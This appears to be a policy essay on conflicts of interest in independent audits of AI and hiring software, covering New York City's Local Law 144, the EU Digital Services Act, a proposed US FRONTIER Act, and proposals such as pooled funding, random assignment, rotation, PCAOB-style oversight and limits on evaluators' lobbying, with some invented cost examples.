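New York City has required audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor check it for bias within the year before it is used, and must publish a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If the tool advances 40% of men and 28% of women, the women's impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40, or 0.70. The employer must publish that ratio. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit the employer from continuing to use the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

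The city's rules define an independent auditor as someone capable of "objective and impartial judgment" on everything the audit covers. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the software's vendor or has a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. These rules are more precise than the Illinois ban, but the limits on jobs and financial interests apply only during the audit, so an auditor can take a job with the vendor once it ends. The rules don't limit repeat appointments or prevent auditors from lobbying for more audits.

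Very few employers appeared to comply. For *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that employers must give applicants. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Although they found reports for fewer than 5% of the employers, the true rate of compliance is unknown, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the law. An outsider therefore can't tell whether that employer is breaking the law, a situation the researchers called "null compliance".

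Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool so much that most companies considered themselves exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor.

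The city did little to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

A mandate may be worth much less to would-be auditors than it appears when it passes. Weak enforcement also limits what the case can show about auditors' independence, because researchers can't learn much about whether auditors are too lenient if hardly anyone commissions an audit.

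### Audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act has a better record of compliance, partly because it covers only a few very large companies that regulators can easily watch. Under Article 37, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether they meet duties such as assessing the risks their services create and explaining how they recommend content.

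The Act deals with the consulting problem that Illinois leaves open. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit in the 12 months before the audit, and it must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. A firm that helped a platform write its risk assessment in March can't audit that assessment in September. An auditor could still sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, and those contracts might be worth more than the audit.

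Under this article, an auditor can't audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee can't depend on the result. The ten-year limit is much longer than Gujarat's three-year limit. The first audits covered a period that began in 2023, so no platform will have to change auditors under this rule until about 2033. A shorter limit would make it easier for auditors to risk displeasing a client, but new auditors would have to learn each platform's systems more often.

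Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the first audits, which platforms published in late 2024. For instance, EY audited Google and Meta, and FTI Consulting audited X. But Holistic AI, a smaller firm that specializes in AI assurance, audited Wikipedia.

Many of the first reports gave a negative overall opinion, which shows that auditors whom the platforms chose and paid were willing to criticise them in public. But the EU's detailed rules call for a negative opinion if a platform fails even one of the duties under audit, so the opinion doesn't show how serious the failures were. Nobody repeated the auditors' work, so outsiders can't measure how much the auditors missed.

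In their reports, several auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. They may have wanted to avoid interfering with an official case, but this left readers with the least information about the regulator's main concerns. Auditors also relied heavily on the platforms' own benchmarks and definitions when the law was vague. An auditor in Illinois will face the same difficulty with a framework that the developer wrote.

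The Commission has enforced the law without depending on the audits. It opened an investigation of X in December 2023, before any platform had published an audit, and fined the company €120 million two years later. Audits seem to work better alongside such investigations than as a replacement.

### The federal drafts of 2026

Congress has considered going further than Illinois. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, contained provisions on independent verification organisations, the licensed private bodies that Fathom campaigns for. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft also covered the workforce, AI literacy and cybersecurity. It included a three-year restriction on state regulation, which could have displaced Illinois's audits soon after they began.

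Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan then put the rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced in July, it would create two layers of outside scrutiny.

The lower layer would apply to developers that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. They would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks. The bill uses almost the same words as the Illinois law on the auditor's competence, financial interests and pay, so it leaves the same doubts about consulting. Unlike the Illinois law, it would cover a start-up that spends billions of dollars but has little revenue.

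The upper layer would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures were adequate. The verifier would send each report to the Department of Commerce and the developer at the same time, whereas an Illinois auditor's report goes to the developer, which passes on a redacted copy. A federal verifier would therefore have less reason to fear that its client would hide a finding.

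To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry as a whole. It would report its sources of funding and revenue and audit its own staff and leaders for ties to the industry. These requirements could cover many of the ties that a ban on financial interests misses, including donations from people at AI companies. But the bill leaves the details to an under secretary of commerce, who would have 180 days to write them and would have to explain how a verifier can be independent of an industry whose largest companies hire it.

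The bill would strengthen the mandate conflict by letting a verifier use its "professional judgment" to decide how often to report on a developer, subject to any regulations and a minimum of once every six months. This flexibility is useful because a company that releases powerful models every month may need closer attention, but it also lets the verifier decide how much of its service the developer has to buy. A developer could choose a verifier that reports less often, so the client conflict would give verifiers a reason to report less.

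A very large developer would need at least one compliance audit and two verification reports a year. If six companies qualified and each audit or report cost $1 million, the price assumed earlier, they would spend $18 million a year, compared with $6 million for one audit each. Follow-up opinions and special assessments after incidents would add to the total.

Other parts of the bill limit evaluators' gains. The under secretary could raise the thresholds that decide which developers are covered but couldn't lower them, so evaluators couldn't gain customers by lobbying the department for lower thresholds. The GAO would report to Congress every year on the number of verifiers, their capacity, any barriers to new competitors, and any threats to verifiers' independence from AI companies. This would give legislators information about the market from a source that doesn't sell verification. The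 GAO wouldn't have to examine whether verifiers' lobbying has shaped the rules.

The bill's penalties could make verifiers too cautious. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer didn't act on. This would give verifiers a reason to look hard for problems, which should weaken the client conflict, but also a reason to report every doubtful case as a deficiency. Rating agencies reacted similarly to the Dodd-Frank Act, becoming more pessimistic but no more accurate.

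Victims of a catastrophe would have little chance of suing a licensed verifier. The U.S. House of Representatives text keeps a liability shield like the one in the June draft, with an exception for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Negligence wouldn't be enough. Under a rule like this, the women with PIP implants could not have won compensation from the certifier for its failure to notice the missing gel purchases.

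In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

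### Which conflicts the rules reach

In the table, a rule counts as addressing a conflict if it removes some of the incentive or reveals it to the people who rely on the evaluator. None of these laws has a rule as direct as the one in Texas that bars testing contractors' agents from sitting on committees that advise officials about school tests.

| Rule | Client conflict | Mandate conflict |
|---|---|---|
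| Illinois: no financial interests and no pay tied to results | Partly; it doesn't mention consulting or repeat work | No |
| Illinois: auditors need experience with frontier safety experts | No | No; it may favour established firms |
| EU AI Act: independence of notified bodies | Yes, including most conflicts from consulting | No; it encourages them to join standards bodies |
| EU AI Act: public declarations by scientific advisers | Partly | Partly, if advisers declare interests in evaluators |
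| EU code of practice: qualified outside evaluators | Partly; it asks for independence but sets few limits | No |
| New York City: definition of an independent auditor | Partly; most limits end with the audit | No |
| Digital Services Act: limits on related services and ten-year rotation | Partly; unrelated services remain allowed | No |
| FRONTIER Act: licences, funding reports and independence from the industry | Yes, if the regulations are strict | Partly; revenue reports would show what verifiers earn |
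| FRONTIER Act: yearly GAO reports on verifiers | Partly | Partly; Congress would get outside advice on the market |
| FRONTIER Act: officials may raise thresholds but not lower them | No | Partly; it closes one way to gain customers |
| FRONTIER Act: protection of verifiers from most lawsuits | No; it removes one reason to be careful | No; it makes the work more profitable |

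## Proposals on who pays, chooses and checks evaluators

Under both the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, developers choose their evaluators and pay them directly. Researchers have proposed several ways to stop developers from doing one or both. They have written much less about evaluators who lobby for audits they hope to sell, so most ideas for limiting that conflict have to come from other fields.

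### Who pays

The best-known alternative to developers paying their evaluators directly is a pooled fund, in which developers pay an independent administrator that hires the evaluators. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed a voluntary fund to which each leading developer might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimated this contribution at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company.

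*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes a compulsory fund with no developers or evaluators among its governors. The fund's administrator would pay evaluators for completing agreed stages of work, and wouldn't pay them more for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the funders nor the original evaluator could veto these. Some of the paper's authors work for evaluation companies. They also want evaluations to cover the many businesses that use AI, as well as frontier developers, which would enlarge the evaluation companies' market.

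If six developers together spend $100 billion a year on AI and a fund needs $30 million a year, the levy is 0.03% of each developer's spending. The $30 million would pay for six audits at $3 million each, $6 million of repeat audits, $4 million of incident investigations and $2 million of administration.

| Developer | Yearly AI spending | Levy | Cost of its own audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | $12 million | $3 million |
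| B | $30 billion | $9 million | $3 million |
| C | $15 billion | $4.5 million | $3 million |
| D | $10 billion | $3 million | $3 million |
| E | $4 billion | $1.2 million | $3 million |
| F | $1 billion | $0.3 million | $3 million |

An equal charge of $5 million each would be simpler, but it would take 0.5% of F's AI spending and only 0.0125% of A's.

The fund weakens the client conflict because A can no longer reward or punish a particular evaluator through its fee. But A supplies 40% of the money, so if the scheme were voluntary and A left, the others' rate would have to rise to 0.045%, even though the fund would no longer have to audit A. The administrator would therefore have a reason to keep A happy. A compulsory levy prevents A from leaving, though A could still lobby for a lower rate.

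Evaluators would also have something new to lobby for. At a fixed rate, the fund's income would double whenever AI spending doubled, even if audits cost no more than before. The administrator could instead set the budget first and calculate the rate from it, as in the example, but evaluators would then gain by arguing for a bigger budget.

The evidence for pooled payment is encouraging but indirect. The Gujarat experiment tested it only in combination with other changes. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, and reviews became faster. But Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal the agency negotiates performance goals with the industry, so companies can evidently keep some influence over an examiner they didn't choose.

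Insurers could pay for evaluations instead. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance, under which insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. As with the AI Underwriting Company's tests, this gives insurers a reason to be strict only about losses they have to pay. Insurers also compete for customers, and one that asks fewer questions may win more of them. Insurers would also profit from compulsory insurance, as evaluators would from compulsory audits.

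Koivula and Tlaie cite an encouraging precedent from Germany, where more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865. The association became the first TÜV. But owners and insurers could learn which inspections worked because boilers exploded often, and nobody wants to learn which AI evaluations work through repeated catastrophes.

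Philanthropists can fund tests that no developer or insurer would buy. They can also stop giving, and some own shares in AI companies. An endowment would make an evaluator less dependent on them, but it would need $750 million, earning 4% a year, to cover annual spending of $30 million. Meta set up a similar fund for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years, but the board still relies on Meta to add money.

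A regulator could also pay evaluators out of taxes. Evaluators would then have a reason to please the regulator, which might welcome alarming findings before a budget vote and reassuring ones after it had approved a model. Brundage and colleagues considered most of these arrangements in January 2026 and recommended none of them, because there was little evidence on how well they worked. They wanted progress towards alternatives by the end of the year, but under that autumn's agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer still chose the evaluator.

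### Who chooses

A pooled fund achieves little if developers can still pick a lenient evaluator. Suppose an evaluator hopes to win the same $3 million audit next year. If the developer chooses and leniency raises the evaluator's chance from 25% to 75%, leniency adds $1.5 million to its expected revenue. If the fund's administrator picks at random from four qualified evaluators, the chance is 25% either way, so leniency doesn't change the evaluator's expected revenue.

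*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that a committee invite bids from evaluators rather than choose them by a simple lottery, which might send biologists to test a model's hacking skills. Each evaluator would submit a plan for the work, and the committee would compare prices only among plans that met its requirements for expertise and security. If several evaluators qualified, the committee would rotate the work or hold a competition. A developer could object that an evaluator had a conflict of interest or lacked a necessary skill, but it couldn't name a replacement.

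The committee that assigns evaluators would become powerful, and evaluators would want it to favour their methods. Drawing lots among the acceptable bids would limit that power. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order a financial firm to undergo a review by an outside expert, appoint the expert itself and make the firm pay. This shows that assigning reviewers is practical in a large industry, though not that it makes reviews more accurate. The American plan to assign credit raters would have been a closer test, but it never took effect.

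*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposed an international body that would accredit evaluators and divide the work among them. Its members would include developers, who could then influence the body that assigned their evaluators.

Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate between developers after a set period. For decades, Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms, and for much of that time a firm could serve at most three terms of three years. Mara Cameran and colleagues found in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016) that auditors became more cautious in the third term, when they could no longer win reappointment. But an earlier paper by Cameran and other colleagues found that audited earnings were less reliable in the first three years after a change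 of firm. A non-renewable term of four or five years might keep most of the benefit with fewer handovers. It would also limit how many evaluators learned each developer's secrets.

Standard contracts are the easiest of these measures to adopt because they don't need a law. AEF-1 already gives evaluators some minimum terms. Brundage and colleagues argue that uniform terms on access, independence and reporting would make it harder for developers to shop around for a favourable auditor. A contract could also stop a developer from cancelling after reading an unflattering draft. However, standard contracts could entrench immature practices.

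Other professions also limit how much an auditor may depend on one client. They often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides more than 10% or 15% of the auditor's yearly fees. A firm needs at least ten clients of equal size to stay within 10%, and at least seven to stay within 15%. If there are only six frontier developers, an evaluator that audits all six for equal fees and has no other clients will exceed both limits, because each developer will provide 16.7% of its income.

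Most evaluators would have only one or two of those clients. An evaluator that earned $3 million from a single audit would need $27 million from other sources to meet the 10% limit. A global accounting firm could do that easily, but a specialist might have to become its subcontractor. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may need to be higher for AI. A pooled fund would replace the developers with a single payer, so a cap would no longer be useful, and evaluators would depend on the fund's administrator instead.

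### Who checks

Accreditation is advance approval from a body that judges an evaluator's competence and independence. In September 2026, California enacted later versions of SB 813 and AB 1405. According to *Key Institutional Considerations*, SB 813 lets evaluators earn a state designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods, but doesn't require developers to hire them. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register by 2029. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, also wants a way to identify qualified assessors.

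A certificate is worth more if the evaluator has to demonstrate its skill. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests borrowing from forensic science, where laboratories receive test cases disguised as ordinary work. An accreditor could slip models with planted flaws into an evaluator's normal work, which would expose unskilled testers. These tests wouldn't reduce the conflict of interest when evaluators lobby for mandatory evaluations, and a slow or expensive accreditation scheme would still favour established evaluators.

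Accreditors can't see how an evaluator behaves once a client is unhappy, so somebody also has to repeat some of the audits. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce order extra assessments of the largest developers to reproduce or validate earlier findings. If leniency is worth $1.5 million, as in the earlier example, and officials repeat one audit in five, the penalty must exceed $7.5 million to deter leniency, even if a repeat always exposes it. Few specialist evaluators could pay that, so the threat of losing a licence would probably work better than a fine. Repeat audits also give evaluators more work to sell, and a rival who carries one out may be too eager to find mistakes.

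### The American audit board and an AI version

Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body for AI auditors modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). According to the Cato Institute, Congress created the board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because accountants' self-regulation had failed. The PCAOB writes auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits and punishes violations. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be current or former certified accountants.

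PCAOB inspectors judged that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence for its opinion in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. That doesn't mean the companies' accounts were wrong, and the inspectors deliberately choose many risky audits, so the figures can't show whether inspections help.

Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) provides better evidence. Some foreign governments had refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so he could compare foreign auditors who faced inspection with others who didn't. Those who faced it warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. This supports the acting chair's claim, in CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025), that investors would be worse off without the board, although he was defending his own institution.

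The firms that the board inspects have sometimes thwarted it. KPMG hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over the lists and over cheating in training exams. In 2011 the board asked whether companies should have to change audit firms regularly. The House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea.

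Politicians can also remake the board. The Trump administration gave it new leadership in February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). The board then proposed dropping some quality-control rules from 2024, including one requiring the largest firms to hire an outside expert to assess their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). By August it was planning to close the office that represented investors (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). A draft House committee bill would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC, according to The Accountant.

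The board has also strengthened its enforcement by creating five new units (Prickett, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*, 2026). The board's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, 2026). That is more than the yearly AI audit market in the largest of the earlier invented examples, so an AI version of the board would have to be far smaller.

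Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. They also suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove members, so that no single government controls the body. That would protect it from upheaval like the PCAOB's recent one, but the US government seems very unlikely to let foreign governments help decide who may inspect its most valuable companies. A more modest rule, modeled on the limit on accountants, could give evaluators and developers one seat each out of seven. The other five members would need their own technical staff to avoid relying on those two.

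Governments could instead do the testing themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't need to win clients, and it can see classified information about threats. But the department that runs it signed an agreement with OpenAI in July 2025 to explore investment in British AI infrastructure, so a damning report on OpenAI could embarrass the department. American officials changed their institute's priorities in 2025, after a new president took office.

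The Washington Examiner commentary on private verifiers argues against simply funding the American institute to run the tests because the tests don't exist yet, but private verifiers would face the same problem. Government testers may be most useful for repeating a sample of private audits, since they don't compete for audit fees and may already have the necessary security clearances.

### Rules on advocacy

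Even an accurate, randomly assigned auditor can persuade a legislature to require more audits than the public needs. There are at least five ways to limit this.

The first proposal is to separate the organisation that campaigns from the one that audits, with different staff, directors and funders. AVERI partly follows this model by choice, because it campaigns for audits but plans to leave most of them to others. Accounting is only a partial precedent. In 2014 Ernst & Young paid about $4 million to settle charges that a subsidiary had lobbied Congress on behalf of two audit clients, but nothing stops audit firms from lobbying for more auditing. Separation could backfire if auditors funded a campaign group with a neutral name, because legislators might trust its advice more than they should.

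Evaluators could also recuse themselves from drafting the rules on who qualifies. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes a similar rule for its fund, under which evaluators could give technical advice on a request for bids but couldn't vote on who won. Fields such as accounting offer a model for extending this to legislation. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance*, the SEC recognises a separate non-profit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, as the author of accounting standards. Its members work there full time and must cut their ties to former employers. The drawback for AI is that people without recent experience may write rules that no competent tester can follow.

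A waiting period would stop an organisation that helped write a mandate from selling the required service for, say, two years. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and developers, but not for organisations that shape the law. American procurement rules come closer to this, because they have long barred a contractor that writes the complete specification for certain products from supplying those products for a time. The rules make exceptions when the government needs the same firm to develop something new, and evaluators would probably ask for the same exception.

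An independent review of costs and benefits would give legislators a second opinion. In several American states, officials review proposals to license a new occupation, which often come from people already working in it. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against such licensing, examined nearly 500 of these reviews in *Too Many Licenses?* (2022) and found that about 80% didn't recommend a licence. Some legislatures created a licence anyway. Someone reviewing an AI audit mandate could estimate the cost of an audit fairly easily, but would mostly be guessing at the chance that it prevents a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act's yearly GAO reports wouldn't have to weigh the mandate's costs and benefits.

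An expiry date would make a legislature justify the mandate again. Texas has reviewed its state agencies this way since 1977, renewing most of them but abolishing some. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act mentions no expiry date. If the Act had one, both evaluators and developers would lobby hard whenever it approached. A few years without a disaster would prove little, so legislators could learn more by asking how many serious problems the audits had found that developers had missed, and how the developers responded.

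### Testing the package on an evaluator

Consider again Ashdown Model Testing, the invented company whose chief executive testified in favor of yearly audits of ten developers at $500,000 each. Ashdown earns $6 million a year, including more than $1 million from one of those developers, Company A. It expected to win four to six of the audits. Suppose the bill passes and Ashdown applies to do the audits.

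If a fund pays for the audits and assigns them by lot among four qualified firms, Ashdown can expect an average of 2.5 audits a year. It can't raise that average by being lenient with Company A, so the measure reduces the client conflict it was aimed at. It also weakens the mandate conflict, because Ashdown's gain falls from between $2 million and $3 million to $1.25 million.

But Ashdown still sells other tests to Company A. At Ashdown's current revenue, a 15% cap on income from one client would limit those sales to about $900,000, so Ashdown would have to give up some of them or be ineligible to audit Company A. Its managers might prefer to keep the existing contract. The audit pool would then lose a firm that knows Company A well but also has an incentive to please it.

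The advocacy rules would affect Ashdown earlier. Suppose its chief executive also suggested that auditors should need five years' experience with frontier developers, which only Ashdown and two rivals have. Under a recusal rule, she could explain to the committee what inexperienced testers get wrong, but somebody else would write the requirement. An independent reviewer would compare yearly audits, at $5 million a year, with audits every two years, at $2.5 million a year. The reviewer might well agree with her that audits should be yearly, since models change quickly.

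A two-year waiting period would cost Ashdown about $2.5 million. It would also leave three firms to do ten audits a year, giving each a third more work. If the rule applied to everyone who testified, knowledgeable people might stay away from hearings. A rule that covered only organisations that drafted the qualification rules would do less harm, and Ashdown could testify and still bid.

After five years the mandate would expire unless the legislature renewed it. By then Ashdown would have hired staff for the audits and would lobby to keep them employed. But the legislature could compare Ashdown's claims about its work with the results of the repeat audits.

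### Whether enough auditors would remain

The strongest practical objection is that strict rules would exclude most of the people who understand frontier models. Many of them own shares in AI companies, and employees of private companies often can't sell their shares quickly. Suppose 60 people could lead an audit. If half own shares in a developer, and a third of the rest left one within the past two years, only 20 remain. In teams of four that each do two audits a year, they could complete ten. That would cover the six audits required by the narrow law in the earlier example, but not the 80 required by the broad one.

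Brundage and colleagues would therefore apply the strictest rules to lead auditors. Someone who recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task under a lead auditor with no such tie, and specialists who own shares would have to disclose them. The paper also suggests training academic researchers as auditors. The exceptions to the strict rules are sensible, but a lead auditor who doesn't understand the work may sign what a conflicted specialist has written.

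Evidence from financial auditing suggests that losing some auditors isn't always bad. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms. These firms tended to do worse work than those that stayed, and their former clients then got stricter audits. But those clients could choose from thousands of other accountants, whereas an AI developer might have only three or four evaluators to choose from.

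Legislators could respond to the shortage by requiring fewer audits at first and adding more as qualified people become available. They should be more wary of relaxing the independence rules for everyone, particularly when the request comes from evaluators the rules would disqualify or from developers who want to keep hiring them.
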